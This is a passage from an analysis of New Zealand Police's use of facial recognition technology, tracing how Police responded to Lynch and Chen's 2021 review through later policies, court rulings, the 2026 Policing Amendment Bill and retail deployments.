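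Three defendants argued before the Court of Appeal in September 2025 that Police should need a warrant to use number-plate software. RNZ's *Lawyers challenge widespread police use of number-plate software as evidence* quotes a defence lawyer calling Police "reckless" for using it without oversight. The Crown replied that retailers had chosen to install the cameras and report offenders. The Otago Daily Times' *Court dismisses appeal over police using number plate technology* reports that the challenge failed on appeal in 2026.

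These rulings give live facial recognition only limited support, because number plates differ from faces. Plates exist so that the authorities can identify vehicles, and a driver can leave the car at home. Even with plates, the NZ Herald reported, the 2023 police policy tells officers not to look up the same car repeatedly within 24 hours to find someone, because this "could be deemed to be a search". A network of face-matching cameras could make the same kind of repeated checks on everyone on a watchlist.

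The most relevant case about faces is the Supreme Court of New Zealand's *Tamiefuna v R* (2025), about a photograph an officer took of a man in public. The Court of Appeal had already decided that taking and keeping the picture for identification, without a good law enforcement reason, was a search (Office of the Privacy Commissioner, *Landmark privacy case from the Court of Appeal*). The Supreme Court majority found the search unlawful and unreasonable because the officer was not investigating a specific crime (University of Auckland, *Police in the wrong over unlawful photo*, 2025).

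*Tamiefuna* strengthens Lynch and Chen's argument because a live camera also captures the faces of people Police do not suspect of anything. Police could answer that they are looking for particular wanted people and would delete images of everyone else immediately, whereas the officer in *Tamiefuna* kept the picture. Parliament is considering a bill to clarify police powers to collect and keep images, but the New Zealand Police Association notes that the bill does not expressly authorise facial recognition.

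### Wales and Scotland

The first court challenge to police use of live facial recognition came from Wales, where Ed Bridges, a campaigner from Cardiff, sued South Wales Police after their cameras scanned his face twice. He lost at first, but in 2020 the English Court of Appeal ruled that the force's rules left officers too much discretion over whom to put on a watchlist and where to use the cameras. The force had also failed to assess the data protection risks properly or to check whether the software had an unacceptable racial or sex bias.

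The same court found the interference with privacy proportionate and did not require a new statute. Lynch and Chen point out that more detailed police policies could have fixed the problem of officers having too much discretion. *Bridges* therefore supports strict conditions on live use more than it supports a pause. The court also relied on the European Convention's right to private life, but New Zealand's Bill of Rights Act contains no specific right to privacy.

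Lynch and Chen used Scotland as their model for a pause. In February 2020 a parliamentary committee found no justification for Police Scotland to invest in live facial recognition, which the force had proposed in its ten-year strategy. Police Scotland replied that it was not using the technology, had no plans to at that time, and would put safeguards in place before introducing it. Lynch and Chen call this a moratorium, although the force set no minimum period and left itself free to change its plans.

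### The seven conditions

Lynch and Chen advised Police not to move towards live use until at least these conditions were met:

- There is a clear purpose, and live use is strictly necessary for it.
- Police have properly consulted the community, especially the people most likely to be affected.
- Police have considered less intrusive alternatives.
- Police have considered and reduced the effects on Māori, children and young people.
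- Accuracy is assured, particularly with regard to bias and discrimination.
- Oversight and governance are assured.
- Victims of misuse or errors have a way to appeal and get redress.

Lynch and Chen warned that the conditions for using live facial recognition might never all be met at once, in which case Police should consider ruling it out permanently.

The list of conditions is demanding but has gaps. Lynch and Chen's first reason for the pause was the lack of evidence that live use works, yet no condition explicitly requires such evidence. Police could hardly show that live use was strictly necessary without it, so it would have been better to state that requirement. The list also omits the legal opinion. Lynch and Chen don't say how accurate a system must be, how long the minimum period should last or who decides whether Police have met the conditions.

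The recommendation is also hard to follow literally. Police are supposed to pause "any consideration" of live use, but they cannot consult people about a proposal or compare it with alternatives without considering it. The sensible reading is that Police may study the technology but should not plan to deploy it.

Later experience with number plates supports the condition on oversight. RNZ (2025) reported that Mike Webb, Police's chief assurance officer, told an internal committee in November 2024 that some staff were using the number plate platforms without a legitimate reason. Staff had also been entering the same plate repeatedly, which could get around the controls on tracking. They cut back after being told to stop.

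### Western Australia's trial

In 2026, police in Western Australia began using live facial recognition from marked vehicles around Perth. According to the New Zealand Police Association, the watchlist has about 4,000 people on it, including people with outstanding warrants, registered sex offenders and missing persons. Western Australia Police say they don't keep the faces of people not on the list, and that the trial is not mass surveillance.

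Western Australia Police reported 900,000 scans in the first three months of their live facial recognition trial and a "tangible increase in community safety" (McConvey, 2026, *Western Australia Police claim LFR trial success after 900K scans*). The number of scans shows how widely police used the system, but not how well it worked. If the system wrongly flagged one scan in 1,000, there would have been about 900 false alerts, and if it wrongly flagged one in 100,000, about nine. A proper test would measure how many alerts were wrong, how many innocent people officers stopped, and how many wanted people they found who would otherwise have stayed free.

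The trial addresses some of the critics' objections. The vehicles are marked, and deleting unmatched faces prevents police from building a record of everyone who walked past. But the watchlist is broad. It covers registered sex offenders as well as people wanted on arrest warrants, so police could learn from an alert where a registered offender was even if that person was obeying every rule. David Tuffley, an Australian ethicist whose concerns the Police Association reports, warns of "function creep", where police gradually find new uses for a system introduced for one purpose. He also warns that officers may trust an alert too much.

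The strongest case for live facial recognition is still an emergency, such as an armed suspect in a crowded city. A police force that has never tested a system would have to choose its software, threshold and rules under pressure, or go without. This is a real drawback of the pause. Police could reduce it without scanning the public, by testing systems on volunteers and writing emergency rules that require independent approval. But a system kept for rare emergencies could also be used on ordinary days, so before buying one, Police would need to decide who may switch it on.

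## The ten recommendations and what Police did with them

Police published the review on 9 December 2021 with their Response Plan, which lists one action for each of the ten recommendations. Deputy chief executive Mark Evans said in New Zealand Police's *Police release findings from independent expert review of Facial Recognition Technology* (2021) that Police would adopt all ten. This was a weaker commitment than it sounds, because Lynch and Chen had worded many of their detailed suggestions as things for Police to "consider", and Police softened some of the firmer ones.

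| Recommendation | What Lynch and Chen wanted | What Police promised |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Live facial recognition | A formal public pause for a minimum period, and until Police meet seven conditions | No deployment, and wider public consultation before any change |
| 2. Face images | One set of guidelines on collecting and keeping them | Rules for images used in facial recognition, including open-source images and pictures of children |
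| 3. Approving new technology | A named person accountable for each approved tool | A named owner for facial recognition, and formal approval of every new use |
| 4. Oversight after approval | Checks that staff keep to approved uses | Continuing oversight and audits to prevent "scope creep" |
| 5. Te Tiriti | Investment in research alongside Māori, and more consultation | Consultation and co-design with Māori; Police will "consider" research |
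| 6. Transparency | A published policy and impact assessments, and perhaps a funded citizens' panel | A policy and impact assessments, and "ways to better understand" public opinion |
| 7. Surveillance in public places | Clear guidance on when Police may capture an image and when they need a warrant | A policy on this, which also covers online sources |
| 8. Third-party systems | In general, the same rules as for Police's own systems | The same rules "in principle" |
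| 9. Ethical use of data | A module for recruits and guidance on common situations | Better understanding of data ethics, which "could" include recruit training |
| 10. Horizon scanning | A list of technologies to watch, more staff to watch them, and measures of acceptable accuracy | A list of technologies to watch |

Police retreated most clearly from the recommendation on research. Nobody had tested how well facial recognition works on Māori faces, and Lynch and Chen recommended outright that Police invest in finding out. But Police promised to "codesign" with Māori academics and community representatives, where Lynch and Chen had asked only for consultation.

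Two suggestions under recommendation 2 do not appear in the ten actions. One was to report the ethnicity of people in the image databases, as already happens with the DNA database, so that the public could see whom Police photograph. The other was to consider harm-based thresholds, such as allowing face searches only for serious crimes. Lynch and Chen also advised Police to avoid connecting open-source images to facial recognition. Police replied that they would "continue to assess use of this technology".

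The qualifier "in principle" in Police's response on third-party systems matters less than it seems, because Lynch and Chen's recommendation was itself qualified with "in general". Later in the same announcement, Police also wrote, without qualification, that they would apply their own guidelines to any third-party system.

### Ending the pause

Police set an easier test for ending the pause than Lynch and Chen did. Evans said Police would not use live facial recognition until they fully understood its effects on security, privacy, law and ethics, and Police also promised to consult the public first. This test would still allow Police to use a system they knew misidentified Māori more often. Under Lynch and Chen's conditions, Police would have to reduce the effects on Māori and be sure of the system's accuracy. They would also need a strictly necessary purpose and a way for people to get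 redress, neither of which is part of Police's test.

The tone also differs. Evans said consulting communities would help Police "prepare for any considered future adoption", while Lynch and Chen wanted Police to accept that the conditions might never all be met.

Amnesty International's *People Have A Right To Privacy And Freedom Of Assembly* welcomed the review, and campaigns director Lisa Woods called for effective and robust regulation. The trade publication Biometric Update reported the Police commitment under the headline *No live facial recognition for New Zealand police in self regulation pledge*. Because the pledge was self-imposed, Police could change it.

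### The 2024 policy

Police issued their first policy on facial recognition in August 2024, more than two and a half years after promising one. It allows searches only on lawfully obtained images, and only for an active investigation or on some other lawful basis. Most of the approved examples are uses that Lynch and Chen had described in 2021, such as unlocking phones, sorting large amounts of video, and searching police databases for a suspect. The list also includes searches for victims and missing people, forensic work on the faces of the dead, and checks for duplicate identities.

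A search counts as retrospective if there is a "significant delay" between the capture of the image and the search. Otherwise staff must treat it as live. Police took this test from the European Union's AI Act, but their policy gives no figure in minutes or hours. A search requested two hours after an assault, while officers are still looking for the attacker nearby, could reasonably count as either. Lynch and Chen treat quick searches as live because officers can act on the match at once, and Police could instead have based their test on that reason.

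The ban on live use has an exception. An officer of superintendent rank or above may authorise a one-off use in "rare and extreme circumstances" where there is an immediate risk to life. Amos, in *Our place in the face race*, gives a national threat as an example. An emergency exception is defensible and the bar is high, but the policy does not require a judge's approval or a report to any outside body afterwards.

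The exception is also hard to reconcile with the Response Plan, in which Police said they would not deploy any live facial recognition and would consult the public before changing that position. In RNZ's *NZ Police finally has facial recognition policy* (2024), Police said they had shown the policy to the independent panel of Understanding Policing Delivery, a research programme on fairness in policing. They had also sought comments from an internal Māori, Pacific and ethnic services group and from Māori members of the expert panel, and had kept the Privacy Commissioner's office informed. They did not mention any public consultation.

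All oversight is internal. A police committee on camera technologies governs the policy, and each tool has an owner at inspector level or above who must ensure it is audited periodically. The owner is typically the manager of the unit that uses the tool, so the person responsible for the audits also has an interest in a good result. Each unit must report its usage to the committee every year, but the policy does not require Police to publish the figures. RNZ obtained the total of 89 searches through an official information request.

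### Criticism of the policy

RNZ reported that the policy was stricter than European law on live use but looser in other ways. In the European Union, a judge or other outside authority would often have to approve even a retrospective search. RNZ asked Police why the policy had no outside oversight and no serious-crime threshold, but its article contains no direct answer to either question. When RNZ asked why the policy did not mention Māori or Te Tiriti, Police described their consultation and said broader work on Māori data was under way.

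That reply doesn't explain the omission. Asking Māori advisers about a draft is useful, but an officer who reads the finished policy learns nothing about Te Tiriti. The policy does rule out systems with an "unacceptable level of bias or discrimination". This covers software that performs worse on some faces, but it doesn't clearly cover the over-representation of Māori in police data, which Lynch and Chen wanted Police to treat as a high risk in any decision about facial recognition.

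The missing threshold may have made little difference at first. According to Amos, the specialist search team started with serious crimes, critical incidents and sexual offences, and also helped with some drug investigations. But its managers wanted to take on other offences as the team gained experience. They chose to focus on serious crime, and they can change that focus without changing the policy.

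Lynch had warned about this kind of weakness in research published in May 2024. RNZ quotes her as writing that even where the internal rules are good, there is a risk of "internal policy settings changing due to changes in leadership or attitudes". Scotland had avoided relying on internal rules alone by adopting a legally binding code for police biometrics in 2021.

New Zealand Police published a new version of the policy in October 2025. They introduced it with a sentence about "appropriate safeguards" taken word for word from the 2024 text, and announced no change to the rules on live use.

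### Photographs of people in the street

Recommendation 2 depended partly on a joint inquiry into police photography of the public, which the Independent Police Conduct Authority and the Privacy Commissioner were still conducting in 2021. Their 2022 report found that officers had no justification for stopping and photographing young people in Wairarapa. According to NZ Lawyer's *Privacy commissioner seeks limits on intelligence-gathering powers in police amendment bill*, officers had taken the pictures "in anticipation" of possible future offences and did not need them for any lawful policing purpose.

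The problem went well beyond Wairarapa. The inquiry found "officers routinely taking, using and retaining photographs when it is not lawful". The Green Party quotes this finding in the committee report published with New Zealand Parliament's *Policing Amendment Bill* (2026).

In 2021 the Privacy Commissioner also issued a compliance notice, a formal order to fix breaches of the Privacy Act. By mid-2026 Police had met every requirement except deleting all the unlawful photographs. The Commissioner's office told the committee that Police's systems could not find them all. Police keep images in separate stores, which limits who can turn up in a face search but may also make it harder to find and delete unlawful photographs.

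Police have improved how they record new photographs. Since March 2026 officers have had to use a digital notebook, which logs the time and place of each picture and requires them to select "investigation" or "noting" as the reason for taking it. "Noting" gives very little indication of whether the purpose was lawful, although officers are also expected to add a description.

The courts then limited what Police could do with such pictures. RNZ (2025) reported that in *Tamiefuna* the Supreme Court ruled out using an officer's photograph to convict the man in it. The Law Association's *TLANZ submission on the Policing Amendment Bill* (2026) explains that the decision depended on Police taking the picture, identifying the man and keeping the image for intelligence use, not only on their photographing him in public. A searchable database of street photographs would involve the same three steps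 for everyone in it.

### The 2026 law

The government responded with the Policing Amendment Bill, which entered Parliament in March 2026 and became law on 24 September, according to New Zealand Parliament. The version that the Justice Committee sent back to the House in July lets officers record anyone in a public place for any lawful police purpose, including an "intelligence purpose", which the bill does not define. An officer only has to consider that the information "will or may" help Police do their work. The committee recommended that these powers start six months after the bill became law, which would be in late March 2027.

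The New Zealand Parliament committee report, in which a majority supported the bill, acknowledges that the bill goes further than people had understood the law to be before *Tamiefuna*, although Parliament's summary describes it as reaffirming a longstanding police ability. The committee added some protections. Police must follow the Privacy Act's principles on collecting information, they cannot use the new powers to avoid getting a surveillance warrant, and the minister must commission an independent review after three years.

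The Privacy Commissioner recommended that Parliament not pass this part of the bill, which he said had no meaningful safeguards. As a fallback, he proposed regulations on how Police store, reuse, audit and destroy the information, with specific protection for children. Police answered that existing law was enough, and that regulations could delay the new powers by at least two years and might require new computer systems. They offered binding internal guidance instead. The committee seriously considered regulations but decided against them. The Labour and Green parties opposed the bill.

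His proposed regulations would have put much of recommendation 2 into law. The change also affects facial recognition, although the bill does not expressly authorise it. Police policy allows face searches on lawfully obtained images, so making more street photographs lawful means more of them can qualify without any change to the policy. The main face database still does not include those photographs, but the policy does not clearly forbid adding them.

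### Does the biometrics code bind Police?

The Privacy Commissioner has also issued the Biometric Processing Privacy Code 2025, which requires agencies to show that their use of biometric technology is necessary, proportionate and accurate. The New Zealand Police Association says Police would have to comply with the code if they introduced live facial recognition. The Association does not discuss retrospective searches, but these also turn faces into biometric templates, so the code would seem to apply to them too.

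The code therefore partly addresses the complaint that Police only audit themselves. The Commissioner can start inquiries and issue compliance notices under the Privacy Act. But he doesn't approve searches in advance, and Police have not finished deleting the street photographs, which shows how long they can take to comply with a notice.

### Facial recognition in shops

Lynch and Chen expected facial recognition to spread in shops, partly because suppliers would build it into the camera systems they sold. It has since spread. The supermarket group Foodstuffs North Island trialled it, and the Privacy Commissioner concluded that the technology could be justified with robust safeguards. By June 2026 the hardware chain Bunnings was using it in 32 North Island stores, according to Local Matters' *Facial recognition rollout reaches Mangawhai* (2026).

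Woolworths told RNZ's *Checkpoint* on 4 December 2026 that it was trialling facial recognition at two Auckland supermarkets, in Takanini and Mount Roskill. News Wire's *Woolworths trials facial recognition in Auckland supermarkets* (2026) reports that the company attributed the trial to a 360 percent rise over four years in incidents involving weapons in its stores.

Suppose a supermarket's system recognises a man whom staff have banned for threatening them with a knife, and the manager calls the police. If he is waving a knife again, officers will come regardless of the match, but if he is only buying milk, the match is the only reason for the call. Lynch and Chen's general principle that Police should treat a third-party system like one of their own implies that officers should not act on the match while Police rule out live matching themselves. New Zealand Police write in their 2024 policy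 that they do "not use the live FRT capabilities of third-party systems", which leaves unclear whether responding to the manager's call would count as using the shop's system.

The policy also does not specify whether Police may give a shop photographs for its watchlist. Lynch and Chen saw some risk in sharing photographs this way and wanted audit logs of all dealings with third-party facial recognition. Police promised "robust governance, oversight, monitoring and auditing" of such systems in 2021, but the policy's section on third parties contains no audit requirement. As more shops install the technology, officers need a clear rule on what to do when a shop reports a match.

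### Which recommendations did Police carry out?

In 2021 Police promised to be "clear and transparent" about how they would deliver the Response Plan. Their web page about Lynch and Chen's work still describes them as "now embarking on" the plan and does not report progress on the ten actions, so outsiders have to work out that progress from other documents.

Police have largely carried out recommendations 1 and 3. They announced the pause, and there is no public evidence that they have used live facial recognition since. However, they set no minimum period for the pause and later added the emergency exception. New Zealand Police's *Trial or adoption of new policing technology* (2022) sets out a five-step approval process that staff must complete before any trial, which the Clearview episode lacked. Police updated the process in 2024, and every facial recognition tool now has a named owner.

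Police have partly carried out five other recommendations. On transparency, they now have a public policy, and in June 2023 they published the expert panel's advice on the review. But RNZ pointed out that their list of technologies left out the tools they use to scrape social media, and they do not appear to have funded a citizens' panel. On oversight, the rules on audits and owners are in place, but the policy does not require Police to publish audit results. Internal checks can work, since Police's own chief assurance officer reported the misuse of number-plate platforms in 2024, though only after it had happened.

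Recommendation 2 is less than half done. Police have the notebook, and tables on their internal site that summarise the legal basis for collecting and keeping face images. But they have not deleted all the unlawful photographs, and the 2024 policy includes neither ethnicity reporting nor a harm-based threshold. On recommendation 7, it will soon be clearer to the public when Police may photograph them, mainly because Parliament has made the power so broad. Recommendation 8 is the least advanced of the five, since officers still have no clear rule on matches from shops.

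The remaining three recommendations are hard to trace. Police consulted Māori advisers on the policy, but neither the policy nor the web page mentions any research alongside Māori. Staff who use facial recognition must have training in its limits, which is narrower than the ethics teaching for recruits that Lynch and Chen suggested. Police follow developments through an Australasian advisory group on facial recognition, and they have asked the expert panel about generative AI. But Lynch and Chen also wanted them to set measurable standards for how accurate the technology must be, and the 2024 policy requires "sufficiently high accuracy" without giving a number.
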